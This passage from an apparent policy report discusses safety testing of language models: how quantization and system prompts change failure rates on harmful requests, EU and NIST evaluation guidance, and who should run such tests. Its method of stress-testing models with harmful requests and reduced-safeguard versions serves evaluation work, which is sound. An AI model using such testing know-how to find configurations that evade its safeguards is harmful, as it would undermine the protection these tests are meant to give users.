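| Judge | GPT-4o mini at temperature 0 |

If a report doesn't state the precision of the model tested, someone with a four-bit copy of Qwen 2.5 7B can't tell whether the published failure rate of about 7.5% came from a similar copy or a more precise one. Testers who use a hosting service can record only what the service discloses, so they should either ask for the precision before they start or run the published weights themselves.

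The software added a short command to the end of Qwen's system prompt. This command remained when the researchers removed the safety prompt, so they call that condition "no safety prompt" rather than "no system prompt". Testers should save the exact text that reaches the model, because it may include more than they wrote. If they also save the responses, others can relabel them with a different judge.

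### What official guidance asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Following the code is optional, and enforcement of the underlying rules starts on August 2, 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). The code's safety chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (*Code of Practice for GPAI*, 2025), so it puts no duty on a bank that builds an assistant on such a model.

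Appendix 3 of that chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 as also requiring developers to draw out a model's abilities with methods that match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. A skilled attacker and an ordinary customer will usually use different configurations, so one test is unlikely to meet both requirements.

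The US standards agency NIST published a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as guidance for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators. The International Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, drew on the draft for three principles in its own guidance: comparability, external validity and cost control.

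Under the network's external validity principle, a test should reflect "as far as is practical" the conditions in which people will use the model. For a customer-facing application, the prompt format, interaction style and task difficulty should approximate real use. The comparability principle requires testers to score every model the same way, but lets them vary prompts and settings when they want to know the best a model can do.

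The guidance sets no standard for how close a test must come to real use. It mainly covers tests of what models can do, and excludes refusal tests, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and tests of agents. The principle would suit those tests equally well, but evaluators who measure refusal rates can't cite the guidance as a standard they have met.

### Should the developer or the deployer test?

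Developers have the staff, the model weights and often the usage records, and one of their tests can serve thousands of customers. But developers can't foresee every system prompt a customer will write or every way someone will compress an open model. Deployers know their own configuration and the requests they receive, but many have never tested a model for safety.

The main obstacle for deployers is likely to be a lack of good test materials and expertise rather than computing costs. They need a good set of harmful requests, a judge that works on their assistant's replies, and people who can recognise a dangerous answer. At 1.4 cents per response, a bank would pay only about $40 to send 1,470 requests to each of two configurations, its own and the one the developer tested. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's draft four-stage method, which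 would help such organisations build their own evaluations. Monitoring after release cannot yet replace testing, because its best practices and validated methods are still nascent, according to a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026).

Mukundan and colleagues propose that providers supply evidence of a system's capabilities and known limits, and that deployers justify its local use. This seems right, but a deployer needs more from the provider than an overall failure rate. If the bank had the failure rate for each type of request, the requests and the judge's instructions, it could repeat the test in its own configuration and compare the results. If the provider worries that published requests will end up in training data, it could keep them private and run the test itself on the bank's configuration.

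Neither developers nor deployers are well placed to look for the worst configuration, because both want to release a product and deployers usually cannot remove the developer's safeguards to test the model without them. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the EU code therefore requires developers to have independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Developers must also give evaluators adequate access, which can include the versions with the fewest safety measures. However, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that the code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice, and that outside evaluators often get limited access, little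 information and little time.

Someone who downloads a model to a laptop is also its deployer, but will not test it with 1,470 harmful requests before using it. The developer and whoever publishes the compressed files are the realistic testers for local copies. They could start with four-bit copies, the most common kind in the scan by SentinelLABS and Censys.
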